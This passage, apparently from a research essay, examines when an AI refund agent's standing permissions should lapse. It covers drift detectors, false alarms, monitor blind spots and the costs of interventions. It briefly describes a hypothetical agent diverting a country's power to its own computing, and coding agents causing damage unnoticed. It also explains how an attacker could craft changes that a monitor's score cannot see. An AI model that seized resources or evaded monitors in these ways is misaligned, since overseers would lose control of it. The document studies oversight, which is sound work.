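ERRAND's facts are easy to recheck, because one look settles whether a path is open. It takes many audits to establish that an agent still deserves a $100 limit, and until they are complete, somebody or something else has to handle the refunds. Zhou and colleagues calculate how much work this involves for agents that reuse stored answers. When the facts behind an answer change, the agent has to go back to reasoning in full until a replacement has passed enough checks. The amount depends on a single number, the certification load:

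Θ = ν ln(1/δ) / (p · KL).

In this formula, ν is the number of changes per decision, p is the audit rate, and δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad answer at some point between consecutive changes. KL is the average evidence each audit provides in favour of a good answer. The formula applies to permissions only by analogy, because the underlying theorem is about stored answers that a verifier can mark right or wrong.

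Suppose that conditions change once per 1,000 decisions, that the shop accepts a 5% risk and audits 10% of decisions, and that it needs to tell an agent that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time. Then

KL = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.144.

This is lower than the 0.225 in the CUSUM example, even though the error rates are the same. The shop now has to show that the agent is good, and each right decision is only weak evidence of that. It needs ln(1/0.05), or about 3 units of evidence, which takes about 21 audits. At an audit rate of 10%, that takes about 208 decisions, so Θ is 208/1,000, or about 0.21. If changes come at random, 1 − e^(−0.21), or about 19%, of decisions fall within 208 decisions of the latest change and have to stay under review.

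Zhou and colleagues prove that no safe method can do better in the worst case as the accepted risk approaches zero. They also calculate exact results for a simple test that restarts at each change. Across 2,520 combinations of settings, the share the test left under review was within about 6% of the formula's value.

If the shop audited 20% of decisions, the share under review would fall to about 10%. If it accepted only a 1% risk, the share would rise to 27%. If the grant lapsed ten times as often, the share would reach 87%, which is a strong argument against conditions that every minor software update would break. A separate grant for foreign orders would have the same problem if those orders made up a tenth of the refunds, because their audits would accumulate ten times more slowly.

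The analogy is too pessimistic if staff decide every refund during the review and their verdicts are reliable, because each decision then also serves as an audit of what the agent proposed. The audit rate is 100% for as long as the review lasts, and the share under review falls to about 2%. The 19% figure applies when the review is weaker than an audit, for example when a second model approves each refund.

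### Conditions that nobody listed

The most obvious weakness of a list of conditions is that it contains only what somebody thought of. If the owners never considered forged photographs, no condition fails when the forgeries begin. Shajari acknowledges that the trading tests cover only dependencies a person had declared, and that a version number cannot reveal a change nobody has reported.

The files in Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's study show how persistent this problem can be. In September, the owner added a check for files that must change together. Outdated counts then appeared elsewhere in the documentation, and checks for those followed on 3 October. References to deleted scripts appeared next. On 14 October, language models found 38 more outdated statements in two audits. Each check worked on the pattern it covered, but another pattern appeared within nine days.

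Supporters of conditions can answer that a grant should list the changes it survives and lapse after any other change. Zhang and Zhang's envelope works this way, so an unfamiliar kind of change to the agent suspends the grant if the monitor detects it. This is practical for software, where somebody can record each new tool or model, but unworkable for customers, who differ in some way every day.

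An end date limits the damage from whatever the list leaves out, but that damage can still be large. If forged photographs add 20 wrong refunds a day at up to $100 each, the shop loses up to $2,000 a day. Under a 90-day grant, a change on the first day could cost up to $180,000 before the owners review the grant. If the shop audited one refund in ten, a CUSUM detector would raise an alarm after about $8,200 in losses. An end date is therefore more useful when losses can't be measured, since it is a poor substitute for a detector when they can.

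Combining the two works better than using conditions alone. Zhou and colleagues compared systems that dropped a stored answer whenever they received notice of a change with systems that also ran a CUSUM-type detector. When every change came with a notice, no outdated answers got through. When some notices were missing, the detector caught most of what the notices missed:

| Share of changes announced | Outdated answers per 10,000 questions, notices only | With a detector as well |
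|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 125 | 13 |
| 50% | 325 | 28 |
| None | 810 | 66 |

Letting a grant lapse at every notice of change can also be too strict. In records of real changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, a typical change affected only about 3% of the answers that could be drawn from a stored item. Dropping the item after each change lowered accuracy by 1.9 percentage points compared with keeping it until a detector raised an alarm. This suggests suspending a grant outright for a new model or a disabled log, but ordering more audits for a small change in prices.

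### Renewals that nobody reads

When a grant lapses, somebody has to renew it, and they may do so out of habit, the way people click through cookie banners. Kadaboina built a system for a consumer technology company that blocked users until they accepted each new version of its terms. The median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen. The records showed who had accepted which version and when, but not whether anyone had understood it. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites a figure from Anthropic that users approve 93% of a coding agent's permission prompts, though many of those requests may have deserved approval.

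A careless renewal can be worse than no expiry date, because it puts a recent approval date on an outdated grant. Staff will be slower to question the $100 limit if they see that the owners approved it last week rather than last spring.

One remedy is to show the owner only what has changed. In Kadaboina's scheme, each clause keeps a permanent identifier, so software can pick out new or changed clauses. The shop's renewal notice could show that the error rate has risen from 5% to 9% and that the ordinary order now costs $130. The number of requests also matters. Kadaboina's scheme can require new consent after any change to the agent's settings, even a trivial edit to its instructions, and the paper leaves open how to distinguish important changes from unimportant ones.

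The shop could also require 21 fresh audits, not just a signature, before the limit returns to $100, so that an inattentive owner could not restore it with a click. Until then, the agent could keep a limit of $25, since narrowing a permission needs nobody's approval. This takes some staff time but avoids a choice between stopping all refunds and renewing the whole grant. Kadaboina suggests a grace period after a grant lapses, in which the agent finishes its current tasks and starts no new ones, but has not yet specified the rules for it. A grace period would suit a grant that had reached its expiry date. If the grant lapsed because somebody had switched off the payment log, the agent should stop at once.

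## Whether alarms come in time and how many are false

An expiry date, a test of losses and a monitor of the agent's behaviour would each eventually make the shop's owners review the grant. They differ in how much the shop loses first and in how often the owners review the grant and find nothing wrong. Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured both on the same set of failures. They had AI agents write programs, froze the programs, and then changed the environment they ran in.

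### Frozen programs in changed surroundings

Each program does a recurring task without calling a language model at every step. To develop a program, the agent runs it, studies its failures and revises the code, keeping a revision only if it does the task better. The finished program then runs unsupervised, and the conditions it was developed for may not last. An agent under a standing grant is in a similar position.

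Three of the study's five task domains are games: the arcade games Seaquest and Kangaroo, and the open-ended survival game Craftax. In the fourth, service autoscaling, a program adds and removes capacity so that a simulated online service meets its targets every hour. In the fifth, AppWorld, a program compiles a daily report from several apps. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote the programs behind the main results, and the study repeated some parts with six other models.

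The researchers changed one regularity at a time, such as what an action does or how an app answers a request. Separate AI sessions that could not see the programs or their results wrote all but nine of the changes. A change counted only if the task was still possible. A program failed if it kept less than half of its original score over ten runs. The researchers gave the records of each failure to several detectors. They also called the original agent back to attempt a repair, whether or not a detector had raised an alarm.

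Three of the detectors correspond roughly to three of the views about when to review a grant. The program's own checks work like stated conditions, since the agent was instructed to write down what each rule relied on and test it at every step. The outcome rule works like an alarm on losses that goes off when a run's successes fall below half their usual number. The general monitor looks for any change. It learns the normal ranges of many statistics from 20 ordinary runs and raises an alarm when one of them leaves its range.

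In three domains the researchers could compare all of them. Each cell gives the share of failures that the detector missed, followed by the share of changed but still working programs on which it raised an alarm:

| Domain | Own checks | Outcome rule | General monitor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seaquest | 52% / 23% | 7% / 11% | 5% / 69% |
| Kangaroo | 55% / 8% | 9% / 0% | 18% / 58% |
| Service autoscaling | 64% / 13% | 8% / 0% | 0% / 52% |

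The general monitor had few false alarms by the usual definition, raising an alarm in at most 3% of runs where nothing had changed. But it also raised alarms over harmless changes. Only 36% of the changed Seaquest programs it flagged were failing, compared with 82% of those flagged by the outcome rule.

These results favour alarms tied to losses, but the outcome rule had an advantage that the shop would lack. A game shows its score immediately and without extra work, while the shop has to audit refunds. AppWorld is closer to the shop's situation because a program there cannot check whether its report is correct, so the outcome rule was unavailable. The general monitor missed 61% of the failures, and the programs' own checks missed 89%. In Craftax, by contrast, the programs' own checks caught all eight failures, while the general monitor was useless because it raised alarms on 68% of days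 when nothing had changed.

A running total of outcomes did not always help either. In Seaquest, a CUSUM detector that tracked task progress missed 67% of the failures, perhaps because a program made only about two rescues per run, so the detector had few outcomes to add up.

The percentages are imprecise. Five changes caused 187 of the 295 Seaquest failures, and the 95% interval around the 52% runs from 32% to 71%. In Kangaroo, with 22 failures, it runs from 13% to 91%. The failures were large by design, since each cut the program's score by at least half. A rise in wrong refunds from 5% to 10% would be much harder to detect than any failure in this study.

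### Why the checks stayed silent

One Codex program for Seaquest steered a submarine that rescued divers. It checked that the number of divers on board went up by one whenever the submarine reached a diver. After a change made the divers swim away, the submarine never reached another one, so the check had nothing to test. Rescues fell from 3.6 per run to none, and no alarm went off in ten runs.

The check was correct, but it covered the wrong step. Cao, Deng and Kersting found that recording how often each check applied would have revealed most such failures. An alarm based on unusual numbers of contradictions missed 61% of the Seaquest failures. When the alarm also counted unusual numbers of confirmations, it missed 15%, with false alarms on about 4% of unchanged runs. The shop could likewise record how often each of its conditions applies. If the grant says that returned goods must match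 the order, and no goods have come back for two weeks, the condition has not failed, but the lack of returns is a reason to investigate.

Telling Codex what its checks were for helped more. In one paragraph added to the instructions, the researchers told Codex that the program would run with nobody watching, that only a broken check could call Codex back, and that an alarm in normal conditions would call it back needlessly. Misses fell from 69% to 6% for new programs in Seaquest, and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld.

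In Seaquest, the gain came almost entirely from one new kind of check. All 16 programs written with the extra paragraph set a deadline for progress, such as requiring a full load of divers to arrive within a certain time of the last one, and none of the 16 written without it did. Without the deadlines, misses would have gone back up to 70%, because the checks on movement, firing and oxygen were no better than before. The deadlines also raised false alarms from 6% to 10% of unchanged runs.

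In AppWorld, the programs compared independent ways of getting the same information. For example, they might request a filtered list from an app, then filter the full list themselves and check whether the two matched. These checks raised no alarms on ordinary days. A deadline would not have helped, since a wrong report arrives on time.

Three open models gained little from the same paragraph. Misses in AppWorld fell only from 94% to 84% for Qwen3.8-27B and rose from 86% to 100% for gemma-4-31B. They also rose from 51% to 87% for Mistral-Medium-3.5, but the 51% makes its earlier programs look better than they were, because half of them raised an alarm every day whether or not anything was wrong. The most likely explanation is that these models had trouble working out what a failure would look like. When the researchers later gave them unlabelled records, the models recognised a change on 62%,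 50% and 10% of the failing AppWorld days, while Codex recognised it on all of them.

Asking for more checks does not make up for leaving out their purpose. When the instructions told Codex to record every kind of object and the range of every number in Seaquest, the resulting monitors missed nothing but raised alarms on 99.8% of unchanged runs. Somebody who writes conditions into a grant should include at least one about the result the principal wanted. The shop's list might cover the model version, the price of an ordinary order and the rate of broken parcels, and still contain no condition that would fail when the agent starts to pay forged claims. A condition that a sample of customers must send back the broken pieces would fail in that case.

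### What a prompt call was worth

Once called, Codex could usually fix the program without knowing what had changed. Of the failures for which no check had raised an alarm, it repaired 69 out of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in service autoscaling and all 55 in AppWorld.

To put a value on an alarm's timing, Cao, Deng and Kersting replayed ten-day deployments in which the change came just before the fourth day. An alarm could trigger one recall of the agent, and the repaired program took over the next day. A value of 1 means the deployment achieved as much as it would have without the change.

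| What called the agent back | Seaquest | Service autoscaling |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| The program's own checks | 0.46 | 0.56 |
| The general monitor | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| A call on the day of the change | 0.86 | 0.83 |

In AppWorld, the checks in the ordinary Codex programs raised the value only from 0.33 to 0.36. The checks in the programs written with the extra paragraph raised it to 0.90, the same value as a call on the day of the change. A better repairer made little difference by comparison. Even a perfect repairer that had to wait for the ordinary checks would have added only 0.01 in Seaquest and 0.03 in service autoscaling.

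In Seaquest, waiting one, two or three days to act on the general monitor's alarm also reduced value, by 0.05, 0.14 and 0.21 respectively. An owner who reads alerts only once a week therefore loses much of the benefit of a fast detector.

False alarms did harm by using up the only repair session before it was needed. Among 61 failing Seaquest deployments, the ordinary checks called the agent before the change in 24, while the program still worked, called it after the change in 15, and never called it in 22. If early calls had not used up the session, the checks would have reached a value of 0.60 instead of 0.46. The limit of one session is artificial, but false alarms also take up time that staff need to investigate later ones.

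The general monitor's alarms on benign shifts mattered less than one might expect because repair sessions were short. In service autoscaling, where a session took 42 minutes on average, the replay could include programs that kept working after a change. The general monitor called the agent in 83% of these deployments, and the programs' own checks did so in 42%. Even if each session used up a full day of the program's work, the general monitor would still score higher, at 0.81 against 0.70. The scores would be equal if each session used up 3.7 days of work. Whether a principal should watch for any change therefore depends mainly on how much work is lost to each investigation.

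### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Hospitals ran into this problem when COVID-19 arrived. The Epic Sepsis Model is software that scores patients for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses reported getting too many. The number "felt untenable", according to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, an account from the university's health policy institute (IHPI).

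*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later confirmed what the nurses had noticed. The study compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because the hospitals had cancelled planned operations, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

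Their weekly figures suggest that a simple monitor tracking the daily share of patients who set off an alert might have raised an alarm one or two weeks before Michigan's pause. Through the week of the first case, that share averaged between 8.5% and 9.6%. It rose to 10.6% one week later and 15% after two weeks. The number of alerts would have given a later warning, because it didn't leave its earlier range until the second week. However, these figures are pooled, and it is easy to pick the right statistic in hindsight.

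Even with an earlier alarm, the hospital would not have known what to do. The patients who remained were sicker on average, so many of the extra alerts may have been correct. Wong and colleagues did not evaluate the model's accuracy. Measured accuracy can hold steady through such a shift, as it did for the X-ray classifier that Kore and colleagues followed through the same wave. The pause may have spared nurses many false alarms or removed useful warnings when they mattered most. Wong and colleagues add that even accurate alerts can disrupt care when staff are short. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study and headed the university's committee on clinical AI, said that even well-resourced hospitals can respond to only so many alerts.

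Epic released a second, clearly better version of its sepsis model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the patients it flagged went on to develop sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version. Most flagged patients still did not develop sepsis, largely because it is uncommon. The share of false alerts looks higher when every score is counted separately. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports about 24 false alerts for each true one. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

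### False alarms across 200 agents

A company with many agents faces the same arithmetic, since harmful changes are rare too. Suppose it runs 200 refund agents, each paying 100 refunds a day, and its staff audit half of them. For each agent, detectors follow three statistics, each with an average run length of 100,000 audited decisions. For a single statistic, that means one false alarm in about five and a half years. For the whole company,

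false alarms per year = 200 agents × 50 audits × 3 statistics × 365 days ÷ 100,000 ≈ 110,

or about one every three days.

Suppose also that each agent undergoes one real change a year, and that the detectors catch all 200 changes. The company then gets about 310 alarms, and about 65% of them follow a real change. But if only one change in ten is harmful, only 20 of the 310 alarms, or about 6%, follow a harmful change.

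Raising the alarm threshold so that the average run length is ten times longer, at one million, cuts false alarms to about 11 a year. For a rise in wrong refunds from 5% to 25%, the formula for the shortest delay adds ln(10)/0.225, or about ten audited decisions. That is a fifth of a day at this company, during which a failing agent pays about four more wrong refunds. Over 20 harmful changes, the extra loss is at most about $8,000. The company avoids 99 investigations, so the higher threshold saves money if an investigation costs more than about $80.

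Most of the remaining alarms would be a waste of time. About 95% of them would now follow real changes, but only 9% would follow harmful ones, because the 180 benign changes still set off the detectors. A higher threshold doesn't help with these alarms, since the data really did change.

A test tied to losses would ignore them. If the company used only such a test, with an average run length of one million, it would get about 4 false alarms a year alongside alarms for the 20 harmful changes, so about 85% of its alarms would matter. But the test would need about 197 audits (roughly four days) to detect a rise to 25% wrong refunds, while a CUSUM detector tuned to that rise would need about 61 (a little over one day). With 20 extra wrong refunds a day, the added delay would cost up to $5,400 for each harmful change.

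### Limiting the share of false alarms

The company might prefer to limit the share of its alarms that are false. Statisticians call the average of this share the false discovery rate. Halme and Koivunen (2026) point out in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* that setting an average run length for each data stream roughly controls the number of false alarms in a given period, but not the share of alarms that are false. In a year with few real changes, 110 false alarms could be nearly all of the company's alarms.

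Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that no detector with a finite average run length can limit the worst-case share of alarms that are false. If nothing ever changes, such a detector will still eventually raise an alarm, and at that moment 100% of its alarms are false. A longer average run length delays this on average but doesn't lower the percentage.

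Their solution is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. They call the ratio of the two "error over patience". If it never exceeds α, then

expected share of false alarms ≤ α × expected length of monitoring,

whatever rule the company uses to decide when to stop and look. For a 90-day grant with 50 audits a day, the length is 4,500 audits per agent. To keep the expected share below 10%, the company needs α = 0.10/4,500, or 1 in 45,000.

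The simplest way to do this is to use one high threshold for all 600 statistics, giving each an average run length of 600 × 45,000, or 27 million. Detecting a rise to 25% then takes about 76 audits by the delay formula, compared with 51 at an average run length of 100,000. The extra 25 audits add about half a day, a small delay for a much stricter guarantee. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also give a method that lowers the threshold when several streams show signs of change together, which would suit a company whose supplier replaces the model behind all its agents overnight. Neither method reduces alarms on benign shifts, because those alarms count as correct discoveries.

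These calculations assume that the thresholds perform as designed, but a small mistake in setting them can greatly increase false alarms. *Recursive Governance* simulates a monitor that compares an agent's recent reasoning with 500 approved examples. One common way to set the threshold is to split the 500 examples in half and measure how far apart the halves usually are. In operation, the monitor compares all 500 with only the agent's latest 100, and an average over 100 examples is noisier than one over 250. As a result, a threshold meant to flag 5% of healthy high-risk agents flagged about 90% of them. Setting the threshold with samples of 500 and 100 brought the rate down to its target.

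### Reviewing first and suspending later

In *Recursive Governance*, an alarm can lead to a review without stopping the agent. If the monitor's score exceeds its threshold by up to 50%, a person reviews a sample of the agent's recent work while the agent keeps working. If the score is higher, the software suspends the agent until it passes its full set of tests again. The software also suspends an agent if nobody settles the review by the deadline, which is 2 days for the riskiest agents and 14 days for the least risky.

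This deadline prevents people from ignoring an alarm forever, but it can cause many suspensions when there are too few reviewers. The threshold for the riskiest agents flags 5% of healthy monitoring windows. With 200 such agents and one window a day, that would mean ten needless reviews every day, each due within two days. If the reviewers fell behind, healthy agents would start going offline, and so would the agents that depend on their output. In the paper's simulation, one agent's failure blocked six others.

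A cheaper intermediate step is to audit more. Suppose the shop normally audits one refund in ten, but audits every refund once its CUSUM total is halfway to the alarm threshold. If errors rise from 5% to 25%, the total takes about 27 audits to reach the halfway point, during which 270 refunds go out. It takes another 27 audits to reach the threshold, but only 27 more refunds go out because every one is audited. The shop pays about 60 extra wrong refunds before the alarm instead of about 107, by the approximate formula for an average run length of 160,000. While the error rate stays at 5%, the total reaches the halfway point at most about once in 400 audits on average, and drops back to zero after about 45 more. The scheme therefore adds roughly a tenth to the auditing work and avoids over 40% of the loss.

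With many agents, staff can direct their audits to where they are most useful. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule by the statistician Dragalin for an observer who can watch only one stream at a time. The observer stays with a stream until its CUSUM total reaches the alarm threshold or falls back to zero, then moves to the next. An auditor could work through agents in the same way. If agents far outnumber auditors, it also helps to raise the totals of unwatched agents a little at each step, so that no agent goes unaudited for long.

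The company can also keep an agent running but let it do less on its own. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) proposes moving the affected kind of task to the next level of supervision when a drift detector goes off. The refund agent might keep refunding late parcels on its own but send all claims for broken vases to staff.

Whether the shop should suspend an agent before reviewing an alarm depends on how often alarms are right. A harmful change costs the shop up to $2,000 a day in extra wrong refunds. If 6% of alarms concern harmful changes, suspending the agent during a one-day review saves at most about $130 on average, but staff have to handle 100 refunds by hand. If handling each refund costs $8 and normally prevents $5 in wrong refunds, the suspension has a net cost of $300, and the shop should let the agent keep working during the review. If 85% of alarms concern harmful changes,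 as in the loss-based example, suspension saves up to $1,700 on average, and the shop should suspend the agent first.

### What a needless stop costs

Checking by hand does little harm, but other interruptions do lasting damage. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a second model that predicted well when an agent was about to fail, with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent that it was probably going wrong. On a question-answering test, one agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38% under the least harmful version of the intervention. Another agent's rate hardly changed.

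Their explanation fits in one line:

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

where p is the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r is the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d is the share of successes that it ruins. On a simulation of household tasks, one agent failed 89% of the time, and a pilot study put r at about 12% and d at about 56%. The formula gives a gain of about 4 percentage points, and the full test found a gain of 2.8. If an agent with the same r and d failed only 25% of the time, the formula would give a loss of 39 points. Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three numbers on about 50 tasks before letting a monitor intervene at all.

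These interruptions came in the middle of a task, which probably disrupts an agent more than a pause between two refunds would. The formula also implies that stopping works best on agents that mostly fail. In *Learn then Bet* (2026), a monitor that halted unpromising runs of a small coding agent saved 34% of the agent's tokens, with a false-positive rate of about 14%. Only 18% of the agent's runs produced correct results, so the monitor would have cut off about 2 or 3 good runs in every 100. At the same false-positive rate, a monitor on a refund agent that is right 95% of the time would stop about 13 correct refunds in every 100. Some runs also recover after an alarm, so *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability* (2026) recommends treating early warnings as chances to change the agent's approach or budget rather than stopping it automatically.

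Stopping an agent may not restore control either. Yan (2026), in *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, reconstructed 30 incidents from public reports about three coding agents. In 16 of them the user noticed only after the damage, and no report described noticing a problem before the action began. Stopping the agent often prevented its next step but left files or records that the user couldn't trust, and some users then had to work out which record of events was real. Yan chose well-documented cases, so the counts don't show how common these problems are. They do give the shop a reason to have each suspension produce a list of refunds approved, paid and still pending, so that staff don't pay a customer twice or forget one.

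In some settings, stopping the agent is the greater danger. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that manages a country's electricity and diverts power to its own computing, which shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of the drinking water. Halting the agent doesn't restart the plants. They take several days to return to capacity, and the population has no other supply in the meantime. A principal who gives an agent such work needs a fallback ready before the first alarm, because neither continuing nor stopping is safe without one.

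We don't yet know how often benign changes would lead to needless suspensions in practice. Zhang and Zhang propose measuring this "false invalidation rate" and how often users have to reauthorize their agents, but they have not yet done so. The shop could estimate the rate for its own monitor by running it for a few months without the power to suspend the agent, while staff looked into each alarm and noted whether they would have wanted the agent stopped.

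## Why a change in the principal's wishes can leave no statistical trace

A trial run of that kind reveals needless alarms, but it can't reveal a change that every monitor misses. Suppose customers have 30 days to return goods, and the grant also lets the agent refund returns up to a week late as a gesture of goodwill. Eight of the shop's 100 refunds a day are for late returns. In June the owners decide over dinner to stop paying these, but each assumes the other will tell the staff, and neither does.

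Customers keep sending the same requests, and the agent keeps paying. By the owners' new standard, the error rate has risen from 5% to about 13%. That exceeds the five-point increase they said they would tolerate, so the change is harmful. Yet the staff, who audit against the old instructions, still find that 5% of refunds are wrong.

### Two shops with the same records

Suppose two shops are identical, except that only the first shop's owners had that conversation. Until somebody acts on it, both shops have the same requests, payments and audit verdicts. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* defines a drift detector as a function that takes data with their dates and returns yes or no. A function gives the same answer for the same input, so a detector that raises an alarm in the first shop also raises one in the second, where nothing has changed.

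Real records vary by chance, so two shops would never match line for line, and the argument has to be about probabilities. Let D be everything the monitor records, including the order of events, and let T(D) be any statistic computed from it. If D has the same distribution before and after the change, so does T(D), and therefore

P(T(D) > h after the change) = P(T(D) > h before the change)

for every threshold h. The right-hand side is the chance of a false alarm. Song's theorem makes this point about a summary that discards information. Here it applies to the complete record, so a more detailed summary doesn't help.

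For a CUSUM detector, every audit has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so KL is 0 and the formula ln(ARL)/KL gives no finite delay. An alarm will still occur by chance, but on average only after 160,000 audits, which take four years or more. By then the unwanted refunds could have cost the shop up to $1.28 million. Lowering the threshold would make the alarm come sooner, but it would have the same effect in the shop where the owners never changed their minds.

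If the owners had told the auditors about their change of mind, a CUSUM detector tuned to a rise from 5% to 13% would have needed only about 250 audits to detect it. But they could have told the agent as well. Section 3.09(2) of the Restatement would not end the agent's authority either, since the agent had no sign that the owners had changed their minds.

### Partial traces and missing ones

Some changes of mind come with a faint trace. Perhaps late returns had become more common, and that is what annoyed the owners. Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, proves a limit on how much a monitor can get out of such a trace:

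best balanced accuracy ≤ ½(1 + δ).

Balanced accuracy averages the share of changed periods that a detector flags and the share of unchanged periods that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores ½. The total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, δ, is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no overlap.

If late returns rise from 8% to 10% of requests, δ is 0.02 for a single request, and no detector can score above 51%. For 1,000 independent requests, δ is about 0.73, and the limit rises to about 87%. When δ is zero, the limit stays at 50% however many requests come in. The same limit applies to running totals such as CUSUM, with δ measured over the whole sequence. Sanderink notes that drift researchers already knew the limit for δ = 0.

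Sanderink studied a model that ranks stocks and estimates its own error on each one. Pooled across stocks, these estimates barely separated bad trading days from good ones (AUROC about 0.55). An index of how well earlier rankings had matched actual returns did better (0.72). In a test on images, pooled error estimates detected corrupted pictures well (0.955), but did no better than chance (exactly 0.500) when only the labels changed.

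*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) reports a larger test on 1,370,742 loans from the lender Lending Club, made from 2008 to 2018. A simple model trained on the 2008 loans predicted which borrowers would default. Four monitors compared each later year with 2008. One tracked the borrowers' features, such as income, another tracked the model's scores, and two tracked how certain its predictions were.

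Solozobov then altered the data in three ways, by adding random noise to some of the features, by adding the same noise and also reversing the recorded outcomes of some loans, and by reversing outcomes alone. These are two of the monitors' readings for 2013, where 0 would mean no difference from 2008:

| Alteration to the 2013 loans | Feature monitor | Score monitor |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 1.890 | 1.029 |
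| Noise in the features | 1.944 | 1.211 |
| The same noise, and 20% of outcomes reversed | 1.944 | 1.211 |
| 25% of outcomes reversed, features untouched | 1.890 | 1.029 |

Across the ten years, noise moved the feature monitor by up to 1.84 and the score monitor by up to 0.92. Reversing only the outcomes, which is pure concept drift, did not move any of the four monitors in any year.

The result was exactly zero, which is rare in experiments on real data, because the monitors never read the outcomes. Reversing a column that a program doesn't read can't alter its output, whatever the data describe. Solozobov therefore calls the result a "structural verification", which confirms that no outcomes had leaked into the monitors. It doesn't measure how often lending changes in this way. Solozobov's *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) reports the same zero on 590,540 online payments,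 for the same reason. That study also mentions fraudsters who deliberately change their methods while keeping their transactions looking the same.

The loan data do show how easily someone could give a monitor undeserved credit. Borrowers changed so much after 2008 that all four monitors were above their thresholds from 2012 onwards, even in the unaltered data. An operator who learned in 2013 that a quarter of the outcomes had flipped would have found the alarms already on, and could have wrongly concluded that the flip had set them off.

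Both researchers conclude that a monitor needs outcomes to detect such changes. This works for stocks and loans, because share prices move and borrowers default regardless of what anyone has told the monitor they want. A goodwill refund has no such outcome. The goods came back five days late in both May and June, and only the owners' view of late returns changed.

### Blind spots that another score would remove

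A monitor can also miss a change that is plainly in its data, though this problem is easier to fix. The clearest examples involve conformal test martingales, a family of monitors that includes Prinster and colleagues' WATCH. ("Martingale" is the mathematical name for a gambler's stake in a fair game.) Such a monitor scores how typical each new case looks, and an imaginary gambler bets on how that score ranks among the earlier ones. The bets use only the ranks, so the gambler can't profit from a change that leaves the distribution of the scores the same, and the monitor misses it.

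*Conformal Blindness* (Hallberg Szabadváry, 2026) constructs such a change from two normally distributed quantities, x and y. Both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is ½, so the best prediction of y from x is x/2. The score is the probability density of y given x, which is the ideal score for prediction.

When both averages moved to 2, y was on average 1 higher than predicted, and the gambler's stake passed 10^255. When the average of x moved to 20 and that of y to 10, a far larger change, x/2 was still the right prediction. The scores kept their old distribution, and the stake shrank. With this score, the gambler misses every shift in the averages for which

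change in the average of y = ½ × change in the average of x.

On a plot, the old and new data form two separate clusters. A score that also accounts for each point's distance from the centre of the old data detects the change. The predictions stayed as reliable and precise as before. The inputs moved but their relation to y stayed the same, which is the reverse of the hidden change in the right verdicts that Solozobov cites this paper to illustrate.

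Hallberg Szabadváry (2026), in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales*, goes on to split any change into a part that a given score can reveal and a part that it hides:

total change = change in the scores + average change among cases with the same score.

Each term is a KL divergence, taken here from the old data to the new. Suppose the shop's score depends only on whether a request is for more than $50. The share of requests above $50 has fallen from 50% to 40%, and the share that complain of damage has risen from 10% to 20% among both large and small requests. The total change is about 0.057, of which 0.020 shows up in the score and 0.037 does not.

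To demonstrate the hidden part, Hallberg Szabadváry trained a model to read handwritten digits and used its confidence in its best guess as the score. A program then replaced each digit in a test stream with one of the five handwritten letters on which the model's confidence was closest to its confidence on that digit. The monitor now received only letters, but the gambler's stake behaved just as it had with digits. When the letters were chosen at random instead, the stake grew exponentially.

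Both demonstrations used a change chosen to be undetectable with the score being used. Nobody knows how often such changes happen by accident, and *Conformal Blindness* suggests that perfectly hidden changes may be rare with more flexible models. However, an attacker who knows how the score is calculated could create one on purpose.

A better score can remove such a blind spot. If the score is the likelihood ratio between the new data and the old, none of the change is hidden, but the designer has to know in advance what the new data will look like. Combining several scores is more practical. Neither remedy would help with the goodwill refunds, because the total change in the data there is zero. If a person reading the raw records could have noticed what a monitor missed, the shop needs a better score. Otherwise it needs another source of data, and the most direct source for an unspoken change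 of mind is the owners.

### Which of a person's wishes should count

The example takes the owners' latest wish as the standard, which is reasonable for a shop. That standard is less obviously reasonable in a case from *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger.

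Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step to earn rewards. In the standard version, the same action in the same situation always earns the same reward. Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for the person's state of mind, which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let the reward depend on it. After the agent takes an action a, the situation s and the state of mind may both change, with probability

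T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

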